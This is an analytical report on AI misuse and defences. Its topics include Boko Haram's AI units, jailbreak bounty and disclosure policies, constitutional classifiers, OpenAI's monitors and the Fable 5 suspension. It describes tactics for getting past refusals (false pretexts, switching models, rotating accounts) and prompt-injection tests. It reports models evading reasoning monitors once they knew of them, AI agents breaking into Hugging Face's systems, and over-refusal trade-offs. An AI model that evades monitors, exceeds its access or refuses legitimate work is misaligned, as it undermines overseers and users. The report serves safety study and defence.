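Security vendors and AI companies can see misuse that never appears on a forum, but vendors gain customers when a threat looks large, and AI companies rarely release the data behind their reports. Hughes and colleagues warn that case studies from these sources may present a small experiment as a major development.

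One example is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers used AI to run much of the operation. As Hughes and colleagues summarise Anthropic's account, the attackers used the model to coordinate widely available hacking tools, which let them work on a larger scale, but they did not use it to invent new methods. Hughes and colleagues also cite a rebuttal suggesting that these uses often failed.

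Security testers routinely run such tools with the target's permission. A model can therefore give much of this help without any single request being flagged as forbidden. The safeguard has to establish who the target is and whether it has agreed, which is harder than detecting a dangerous instruction. An attacker who lies about having permission may get the same help as an honest customer.

### Boko Haram's AI units

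The most detailed evidence of misuse by an armed group comes from northeast Nigeria. In July 2026, University of Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich published a study based on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement. Boko Haram's two main factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek before, during and after attacks, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

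Foreign jihadists, including some linked to Islamic State, came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders. One session had 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The trainers provided laptops, set up accounts and taught people to write prompts and jailbreak models. Both factions then created specialist AI units. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that each unit had between five and 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves, so they sent questions to the units or their commanders and received answers.

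Some of this help did not involve bypassing a safeguard. Advice on repairing a vehicle or organising supplies is useful to almost anyone, and there was no obvious reason for the model to refuse it. In one case, fighters used AI to work out how to get motorcycles across the trenches around a fortified base, but a sports rider could just as easily ask how to jump a ditch on a motorcycle.

Safeguards are supposed to block requests about explosives. Former members said the tools sometimes refused, but trained users could get round the refusals, for example by giving a false reason for asking. If one model still refused, they tried another. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's summary that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards".

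In other cases, the safeguards may have failed without an attack. One former member told Juelich that people simply asked the AI how to build a bomb and got an answer. The interviews can't always establish whether an attack took place, because interviewees were recalling conversations from months or years earlier, and many would have heard the answers second-hand from an AI unit.

The study does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities. Former members credited AI with more powerful explosives and with attacks that used smaller, better coordinated units. They may have been right, but the group was also receiving training, equipment and advice from abroad, which could have caused the improvements instead. According to HSToday, Juelich does not claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. ASIS International quotes a stronger claim from her report, that several improvements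 together enabled coordinated drone attacks that no single improvement could have. The two accounts are consistent if the group might have achieved some of those improvements without AI.

The interviews took place in 2025 and 2026, according to Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), but they mostly describe AI use in 2024. AI companies responded that their safeguards have become much stronger since then. The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 suggest this is true of some companies' newest models. But Juelich did not test whether the same tactics would still work, and a group that switches between models needs only one whose safeguards have not improved.

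The factions' organisation may be a more lasting problem than any one technique. Their AI units managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, with help from contacts outside Nigeria, and switched to another account if a company blocked one. Closing accounts delays a lone user much more than a group that has replacements ready. Juelich argues that companies should test their safeguards against trained groups whose members share methods and keep coming back.

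### When no jailbreak is needed

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, tested how often models help without a jailbreak. Its executive director, Adam Hadley, said in its announcement that many models gave meaningful help with making a bomb or planning a mass-casualty attack when asked simple, single questions.

*Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that almost a third of responses in the pilot run gave meaningful uplift. ASIS International reports that models refused 57 per cent of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases. If both figures come from the same run, about a tenth of responses neither refused nor gave meaningful uplift.

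These are averages over many models, so they could hide the large differences between companies that FAR.AI found. They also depend on what the testers counted as uplift. But they are a reason not to treat every harmful answer as the work of a skilled attacker. *Guardrails Under Test* distinguishes a model's capability, which limits how much help it could give, from its safeguards and general willingness to answer, which determine how much it does give. Making jailbreaks harder doesn't stop a model from answering questions that it already answers without one.

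### Misuse that nobody sees

Records of misuse include only what somebody noticed. Suppose 900 clumsy people and 100 skilled ones misuse a model, and the company detects 90 per cent of the clumsy users but only 10 per cent of the skilled ones. Its records will contain 810 clumsy users and ten skilled ones. Skilled users are 10 per cent of those who misuse the model but only about 1 per cent of those recorded. An analyst with only these records would conclude that nearly all misuse is amateurish.

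Changes in the number of reported cases can also mislead. If a company reports twice as many cases this year, misuse may have doubled or detection may have improved. A drop may mean that attackers gave up or got better at hiding. The forum data avoid some of this problem because they don't depend on a company's detection, but they miss people who never post.

Records can establish that a kind of misuse happens, and sometimes how, but they don't provide the number of attempts or the probability of success needed to calculate expected harm. They also can't show how many attacks the safeguards prevented, because someone who gives up after a few refusals usually leaves no public trace.

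### Bounties that come with silence

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a researcher who finds a universal jailbreak and has no wish to misuse the model often has no good place to report it. Both have direct experience of the problem, as Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and FAR.AI tests models for developers and governments. They also have an interest in the outcome, since better reporting channels would make work like theirs easier.

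OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that get models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement that forbids them to reveal what they find. The company then judges how serious each finding is by criteria the researchers can't see.

The non-disclosure agreements have no obvious end date. Anthropic's forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without the company's permission, even after the company has fixed them. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. It is unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness, so jailbreaks that work on many models may be the hardest to report to every company affected.

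Companies have good reason to require some secrecy, because a published jailbreak could help criminals before it is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but object that permanent silence protects a company's reputation more than it protects the public. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bounty programme, asks why anyone would sign a secrecy agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when they may not be paid.

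The terms may drive away some of the people companies most need. When OpenAI offered a bounty for biology jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, users of the forum Hacker News mostly criticised it. One wrote that the work was well within their interests but signing such an agreement was a lot to ask. A few comments can't show how many skilled researchers stayed away, but a company could lose findings this way without knowing it.

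Companies have another conflict of interest when they grade findings about their own models. Developers like to announce that outside testers failed to break their models, so they have a reason to classify a finding as minor. Gleave reports that companies dispute how serious FAR.AI's results are and decide alone when to act, even though FAR.AI knows people at many of them. A shared severity scale, like the one Anthropic has drafted for computer security, could reduce these disputes, particularly if someone outside the company applied it.

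### Companies with no channel at all

Where Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI have programmes for reporting security flaws, they exclude jailbreaks and cover conventional problems such as stolen data or access to another user's account.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google considers a disclosure programme the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them requires long-term work across several disciplines. Google prefers users to report bad answers inside the product. Its view has some merit, since a programmer can often fix a software flaw by correcting a line of code, while a developer who blocks one jailbreak may leave many similar ones working. The reasons Wei and colleagues gave for gaps in safety training also suggest that no single repair will remove them all.

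Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Even if they are wrong and repairs are slow, a company can accept a report without promising a quick fix, and the report could still help it decide which long-term work is most urgent.

They also tried Google's own reporting tools. A user can mark an answer as unsafe, but receives no acknowledgement and can't find out whether anybody acted on the report. On a separate form for legal complaints, Google states that it does not guarantee any action. Neither tool has a place to describe a technique rather than one bad answer, so they are unsuitable for reporting a universal jailbreak.

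SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have acted without telling him, but he could not tell whether it was still safe to stay silent.

Fear of lawsuits may explain some of this. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer who records a risk could help future plaintiffs prove negligence. A company might therefore prefer not to acknowledge a report, although ignoring a documented warning could also look bad in court. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in support of a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, though OpenAI later retreated from that position. The testimony shows that at least one company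 takes liability seriously, but not that any company ignored a jailbreak report because of it.

Researchers face legal risks. Looking for harmful answers breaks most developers' terms of use, and companies' promises not to take legal action against people who report ordinary security flaws may not cover jailbreaks, so a cautious researcher could reasonably decide not to report one.

### Anthropic's open programme for computer security

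After the US government suspended access to Fable 5, Anthropic set up a much more open programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of the model. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they are free to tell other companies that have the same problem.

Anthropic's biology and chemistry programme remains closed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk does, since the government had acted over computer security. Another explanation is that a jailbreak for weapons information may be more dangerous to discuss, because a few leaked answers could do lasting harm. That would justify keeping the harmful answers secret, but not forbidding a researcher to say, after the repair, that a jailbreak had existed.

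The open programme pays nothing, although Anthropic argued earlier that a lack of well-paid, legitimate channels is a risk because a researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. People who want credit or want the problem fixed may report without payment, but those who find weaknesses for a living have less reason to. A criminal buyer may offer them a lot of money for a jailbreak of one of the strongest models.

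### A clearinghouse and a time limit

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose changes that companies could make now. Non-disclosure agreements would cover full prompts and harmful answers, but would let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. The agreements would also allow reports to governments and other affected companies. Companies would publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year and let an independent expert hear appeals.

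In the longer term, they want a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would receive reports and pass them to every affected company. It would check submitters' identities, judge all findings by the same criteria and pay bounties from a fund the companies pay into. It would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received for each model and how long they took to fix. Those figures would fill some of the gaps in today's records, but they would cover only reported jailbreaks.

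Computer security has had something similar since 1988. The CERT Coordination Center at the Software Engineering Institute receives reports of software flaws, works with the companies concerned and helps arrange publication after a repair. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on companies choosing to take part.

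The strongest argument for temporary secrecy is that publishing a jailbreak lets many more people use it before the developer fixes it. Suppose ten people know a jailbreak that the developer can fix in 30 days. If one of them publishes it on the first day, thousands of people could use it for a month, but if they wait until the thirty-first day, readers learn about an attack that no longer works on that model. Publishing early might make the developer work faster, but the fix would have to come most of a month sooner to make up for the extra users.

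The argument weakens over time, because other people may discover the same weakness independently and a company that can count on silence has less reason to hurry. A fixed waiting period gives the company time to fix the weakness without letting it suppress the finding. Under the older practice in computer security, researchers therefore agreed to wait a few months before publishing and could warn affected parties privately in the meantime.

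Jailbreaks fit this arrangement less neatly than software flaws do. If the same technique works on an open-weight model, the developer can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded, so no waiting period will make full publication safe. Researchers could still report that the weakness exists, which models it affects and what kind of help it unlocks, while withholding the prompts.

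## Evidence on filters, monitoring and rapid repair

A report of a jailbreak protects the public only if the developer can use it to improve its defences. Safety classifiers are the easiest layer to improve quickly, because they are much smaller than the model they protect and the developer can retrain them without changing that model.

### From written rules to a trained filter

Anthropic builds its classifiers from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the filter should block and allow. Sharma, Tong and colleagues introduced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025). In one of their examples, the rules allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. The rules must also cover harmless content, because otherwise a filter could learn to block anything that mentions chemistry.

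A language model then writes a large number of requests and answers that fit each rule, both forbidden and allowed. Software translates many of them into other languages or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, so the training set includes disguised requests as well as plain ones. Each example comes from a known rule, so the developer knows whether to label it harmful or harmless.

The developer trains the classifier, itself a language model, to predict these labels. For the cooking assistant that must not give nut recipes, the rules might forbid walnuts and allow nutmeg. The training set would contain thousands of requests for walnut cake, some in Welsh, and thousands for nutmeg biscuits. The developer can easily produce examples in other languages, which reduces the problem of mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described.

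One classifier checks the request before it reaches the model. Another checks the answer as the model writes it and estimates, after each token, whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer before it is finished. After changing a rule, the developer generates new examples and retrains the classifiers.

### What two generations of classifiers achieved

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to make it answer ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined here as one technique that gets answers to most of the questions, in about as much detail as an unguarded model would give. But the prototype blocked too many harmless requests and cost too much to run as a public service.

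A later version was practical enough to use. In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, it cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 per cent. Anthropic invited the public to attack it in February 2025. In about a week, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on eight questions. Four got the model to answer all eight, one with a universal jailbreak. The prototype had withstood a similar number of hours of attack, so its greater strictness probably explains part of the difference, though the two groups of testers may also have differed in skill.

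*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) corrected a weakness in the earlier design. An answer can look harmless without its question, so the new "exchange classifier" evaluates both together. To reduce computation, a probe screens all traffic first and passes only suspicious exchanges to this classifier. The probe needs much less computation than the classifier because it is a small calculation on activations that the model has already produced.

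| | Prototype | Early 2025 version | Constitutional Classifiers++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of human attacks | About 3,000 | About 3,700 | About 1,700 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Effect on ordinary traffic | Too many refusals for public use | Refusals up 0.38 percentage points | 0.05 per cent of requests refused |
| Extra computing cost | Too high for public use | 23.7 per cent | About 1 per cent |

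Testers of the newest version made about 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability, but it was not a universal jailbreak because it did not unlock all eight target questions in full detail. If discoveries come at random, this result makes it unlikely that attackers need fewer than about 570 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. That is a large improvement on the 10 minutes UK AISI once needed to break another company's biology safeguards. But if 30,000 members of the public each tried for an hour, their combined time would be more than 50 times those 570 hours, though few would be as skilled as the testers.

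Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in October 2025 that attackers who adapted to a defence could defeat most of a dozen published defences that had looked strong in their original tests. Anthropic's testers could adapt their attacks, which makes its results more convincing than those from a fixed list of attacks. Even so, Zhu and colleagues later tested an automated attack that evaded Anthropic's classifier on at least 23 of 25 biology requests.

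Anthropic designed these tests and judged the results, though outsiders did much of the attacking. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 is more independent evidence. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of their opinion, and it includes no figures.

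### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Even an accurate filter blocks far more harmless requests than harmful ones when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and the filter catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the rest. It stops 95 harmful requests but also blocks about 5,000 harmless ones.

If h is the share of all requests that are harmful, c the share of harmful requests caught and f the share of harmless requests blocked, then

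harmful share of blocked requests = hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

In this example, about 1.9 per cent of blocked requests are harmful. Catching all 100 harmful requests would raise that share only to 2 per cent. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.05 per cent, would raise it to 16 per cent, but the filter would still block about 500 harmless requests.

Using two stages makes it affordable to examine suspicious requests carefully. Suppose the first stage flags 98 per cent of harmful requests and 5 per cent of harmless ones. The second stage examines only the flagged requests, and blocks 97 per cent of the harmful ones and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Together they catch about 95 per cent of harmful requests and block 0.5 per cent of harmless ones, as in the example above. If the second stage costs 50 times as much per request as the first, using both costs 3.5 times as much as the first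 alone, while running the second on every request would cost 50 times as much. However, the second stage cannot catch the 2 per cent of harmful requests that the first one misses, so the first has to be easy to trigger.

The base rate also affects what a company should do after a block. If 98 per cent of blocked users have done nothing wrong, a single block is a poor reason to close an account. A fallback is milder, since the user still gets an answer. OpenAI offers a similar option for GPT-5.6 Sol, letting users easily retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. It added this option because the model's computer security safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. That activity may include many false positives, so the figure does not mean that the safeguards stop ten times as many attacks.

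### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin.

Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100, and disguising a dangerous request lowers its score from 90 to 40. A filter that blocks everything above 50 would let the disguised request through. Lowering the threshold to 30 would stop it, but would also block every harmless request that scores between 30 and 50.

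Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In the month before launch, it also moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards.

A wide margin also makes the company's own record look better. Anthropic classes a jailbreak that reaches only the margin as minor, so the more harmless material the company blocks, the more jailbreaks will count as minor. This classification is reasonable if the unlocked material is harmless, but its effect on the company's record is another reason to have someone outside the company judge how serious a jailbreak is.

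When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions involved a fallback. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05 per cent of requests in the earlier classifier test, because one session can contain many requests. If each session had 20 requests, a filter that blocked one request in 400 at random would interrupt about 5 per cent of sessions. The figure is also an average, and fallback rates varied widely between users, so a programmer might never have seen a fallback while a biology student would have seen them constantly.

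### Fable 5's biology filter after August

In August 2026 Anthropic made the biology filter much less strict. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent.

Fable 5 could then help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and it could give doctors and nurses more support with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

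A company can reduce false positives by requiring a higher danger score before it blocks a request, which lets more of the dangerous requests through, or by training the classifier to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones more accurately. Anthropic attributes the August change to a more accurate classifier. It says it verified that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gives no before-and-after figures for dangerous requests that get through. The 85 per cent figure is therefore evidence of greater convenience, but it doesn't show whether the change reduced safety.

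The filter still places a heavy burden on legitimate scientists, including those who might gain most from a strong model in biology. Anthropic accepts that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It gives two examples to explain why beneficial and harmful biology are hard to separate. Researchers have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

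Anthropic replies that a biological attack could be catastrophic, and that its tests show Fable 5 could significantly help an attacker. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. This is a good argument for programmers and other users who got the model sooner, but a weaker one for virologists, who would have had to wait either way. Anthropic's solution for scientists is trusted access, and its success depends largely on how many of them can get it and how quickly.

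### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI has reorganised its defences since July 2026, when AI agents taking a computer security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes layered defences during research, internal use and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools. The incident showed that isolated computing environments could not contain highly capable models on their own.

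OpenAI uses a two-stage monitor to catch customers' misuse of GPT-6 Astra. Fast classifiers first decide whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or computer security. If any of them flags it, a second model, called a safety reasoner, classifies the answer under OpenAI's policy and blocks it if it is high-risk. The first stage checks only the topic, so a harmless question about proteins should trigger it and then pass the second stage.

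Some of the fast classifiers read the model's activations. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune new versions of these classifiers for each model.

Another monitor checks for harmful actions that the user did not ask for, such as an agent deleting data without permission. It reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If it detects a serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. But it runs alongside the agent, so some harm may occur before it does so. OpenAI also warns that its extra checks may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that seem unrelated to computer security.

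A monitor that depends on the chain of thought may become less useful as models improve. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to attack a planted target and gave one monitor only the model's reasoning. That monitor caught every successful attack when the model did not know about the monitor. When OpenAI mentioned the monitor to the model, the model wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. A monitor that could also see the model's actions still caught them all.

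UK AISI provides some independent evidence for this concern. It found that GPT-6 Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93 per cent of samples, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not test whether the model could use this ability to evade a working monitor. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the November release, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some of OpenAI's tests. He expects these monitors will soon be of little use in the cases that matter most. The planted-target test suggests that monitors of actions will stay useful for longer, at least when the harmful action is obvious.

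### Jailbreak results for GPT-6 and its successors

GPT-6 Astra is the strongest model in a family that also includes GPT-6 Sol, which costs less, and GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI tested all three on the same fixed set of jailbreak prompts, with the classifiers and monitors switched off. The table shows the percentage of attacks each model refused.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
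|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Computer security | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

OpenAI's attacking models wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so comparisons within the GPT-6 family are fairer than comparisons with those earlier models. Astra did best in every category, but Luna beat Sol on computer security, so resistance did not always rise with price. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's high scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

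Prompt injection also became harder. Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks from its competitions. Each attack hid instructions in material that an agent had to read. With up to 15 attempts in each scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5 per cent for Astra, compared with 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra's greater resistance came with more unnecessary refusals. In OpenAI's biology tests, unsafe responses to the most severe requests fell from 5.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2 per cent for Astra, while refusals of harmless requests doubled from 1.1 to 2.2 per cent. The rates in ordinary use are probably different because these questions were chosen for testing.

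The next release was less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects. According to Mowshowitz's summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, the company saw jailbreak resistance decline in both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. He thinks the adjustment solved part of the problem. Meta's Llama models had also lost resistance between versions.

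### Testing one layer at a time

An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how a strong safeguard can make a weak one hard to notice. Before the model's release, SecureBio, an independent organisation that evaluates biological risks from AI, received several versions with the same underlying model but different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test in which an agent tries to get past the screening that companies use to spot dangerous orders for synthetic DNA.

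With the biology classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1 per cent of these requests. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions. Sometimes the new model replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but a user could have applied the same approach to the dangerous sequence.

With the full production safeguards on, the system blocked every request throughout the assessment, so a test of the finished product alone would have missed the fault. SecureBio argues that the model's own refusals still matter, because a jailbreak may get past the classifiers and a company may switch them off for trusted users.

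SecureBio got access on 26 October and reported its preliminary findings four days later. On 6 November OpenAI supplied an updated version, which refused every request on the same test even with the classifiers off. The public release followed on 17 November. The repair was fast, taking one week from the report, but a perfect score on the test that revealed the fault doesn't prove that the repair works on other tasks.

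OpenAI reports that in SecureBio's earlier assessment of GPT-6 Astra, the safeguarded model refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3 per cent compared with 99 per cent. The same trade-off showed up in OpenAI's own biology tests, so it is unlikely to be specific to the company's questions.

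### What rapid repair involves

To repair a classifier after someone discovers a new jailbreak, the developer first reproduces the attack, then adds examples of it to the training data, retrains the classifier and checks that older jailbreaks still fail. The repair can be quick but still inconvenience users. The classifier that Anthropic added after a report by Amazon researchers blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

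OpenAI tested whether its repairs held on GPT-6 Astra. Earlier computer security jailbreaks no longer produced a working exploit on OpenAI's benchmark, and neither did systematic variations of known attacks. This suggests that the repairs cover more than the exact wording of an attack. But new kinds of attack remain. A search for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and OpenAI had to repair those too.

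Part of that search used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100 chip. OpenAI reported 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the 200,000 figure is only a partial count, and the company says its attacking models now use computing power more efficiently. The search also had access to the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies, which gave it an advantage over outsiders.

Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked Astra and were told which layer had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require an attack both to unlock forbidden help and to leave the model able to do the task well. This is stronger evidence than an automated test on fixed prompts, but it is OpenAI's account of work by firms with which it has long relationships, judged by criteria OpenAI set.

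OpenAI runs a rapid-response programme around the clock, and Anthropic announced in June that it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels at all hours. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms their severity. These arrangements shorten the time a jailbreak keeps working after the company learns of it, but they don't help the company learn of it sooner.

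### Reviewing accounts

Looking at whole accounts helps with the base-rate problem, because harmful users tend to trigger a filter repeatedly. The million requests in the earlier example might have come from 50,000 people who sent 20 each, with five of them sending all 100 harmful requests. If the company reviews only accounts with at least three blocks, and harmless blocks happen at random, it will review about seven harmless accounts along with the five harmful ones. Reviewing each blocked request separately would mean reading more than 5,000 requests.

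This works even when harmful users partly succeed in disguising their requests. If they reduced the filter's chance of catching each request from 95 to 30 per cent, each of them would still have a 96 per cent chance of being blocked at least three times.

This approach is weak because filters don't block harmless requests at random. If 50 of the harmless users are virologists and the filter blocks half their requests, nearly all of them will be on the review list, outnumbering the harmful users ten to one. A reviewer then has to tell virologists from people pretending to be virologists, and can't do that from the number of blocks.

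Trained staff at OpenAI assess flagged accounts by looking at the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time. In biology and computer security, OpenAI may then watch an account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for trusted access or restrict the most advanced capabilities. In more serious cases it suspends or bans the account. A business customer that serves many people through one account can attach an identifier to each person's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the rest. OpenAI concedes that action against accounts is imprecise in fields where so much work is dual-use.

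Account review has much less independent evidence behind it than the other layers. UK AISI, FAR.AI and SecureBio have tested whether models and filters allow harmful help. Their results do not show how long an ordinary customer could keep attacking before losing an account, or how often reviewers ban innocent people. The former Boko Haram members described switching to another login, which is a reason to doubt how well account review works against organised groups.

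### The privacy cost of keeping records

Reviewers can find patterns only if the company keeps conversations or some record of them. The 30 days of Fable 5 traffic that Anthropic stores will include medical questions, unpublished research and companies' confidential code, nearly all of it from people who have done nothing wrong. A thief could steal stored conversations, or an employee could misuse them. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must follow confidentiality rules. These measures reduce the danger, but customers have to trust that OpenAI enforces them.

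A company can also monitor requests without keeping them. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for business customers. Willing (2026) reports in *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* that the company checks for risky activity but does not retain prompts or answers after processing a request, and that its staff cannot review customers' content.

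Keeping less information makes some kinds of oversight harder. OpenAI applies customers' no-retention agreements to its monitor for unauthorised actions, so it can't always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation. Some API requests also arrive without a lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can check each one separately but can't link them into a sequence or pause the conversation automatically. This would also help an attacker who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking steps.

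## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic withdrew it from all users in response to a US government order over a reported jailbreak. The model was unavailable for more than two weeks, whereas developers normally repair a safeguard while the model stays on sale. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model.

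### Testing before the launch

Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June with the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so only its safeguards kept Mythos 5's hacking abilities from the public. Anthropic says the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards in the weeks before the release. Participants in an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. One outside partner sent single requests for help with planning a cyberattack, developing exploits or evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner added one of 30 public jailbreak techniques.

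UK AISI got further. According to SC Media, the institute needed a few hours to develop a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, and about two days to extend it so that an agent would take several malicious steps. It did not get the agent to complete a long attack. These were interim results from a short test with newly adapted methods, so the times can't be compared with those from UK AISI's other tests.

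Anthropic disclosed at launch that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic released the model anyway because it aimed to make such jailbreaks difficult, not impossible. A source close to the company says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic told the government about the planned release several times and that the government did not object.

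### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

In the first days after the launch, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way around one of Fable 5's refusals and reported it to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with people on several sides.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him, including those from other companies. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. Anthropic believed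 the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

On Friday the government demanded that Anthropic fix the fault or withdraw the model. The formal directive, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, required government approval before any user abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

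Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. A company that already knew its customers' nationalities might have kept serving the Americans.

### Conflicting accounts of that Friday

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's account on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the government had then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once the company had fixed the problem. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, accused the company of a "lack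 of seriousness" and said that a prompt fix or pause would have avoided the order.

An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and offered no details of the threat. Anthropic says that the directive did not explain the national security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. But the company had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order.

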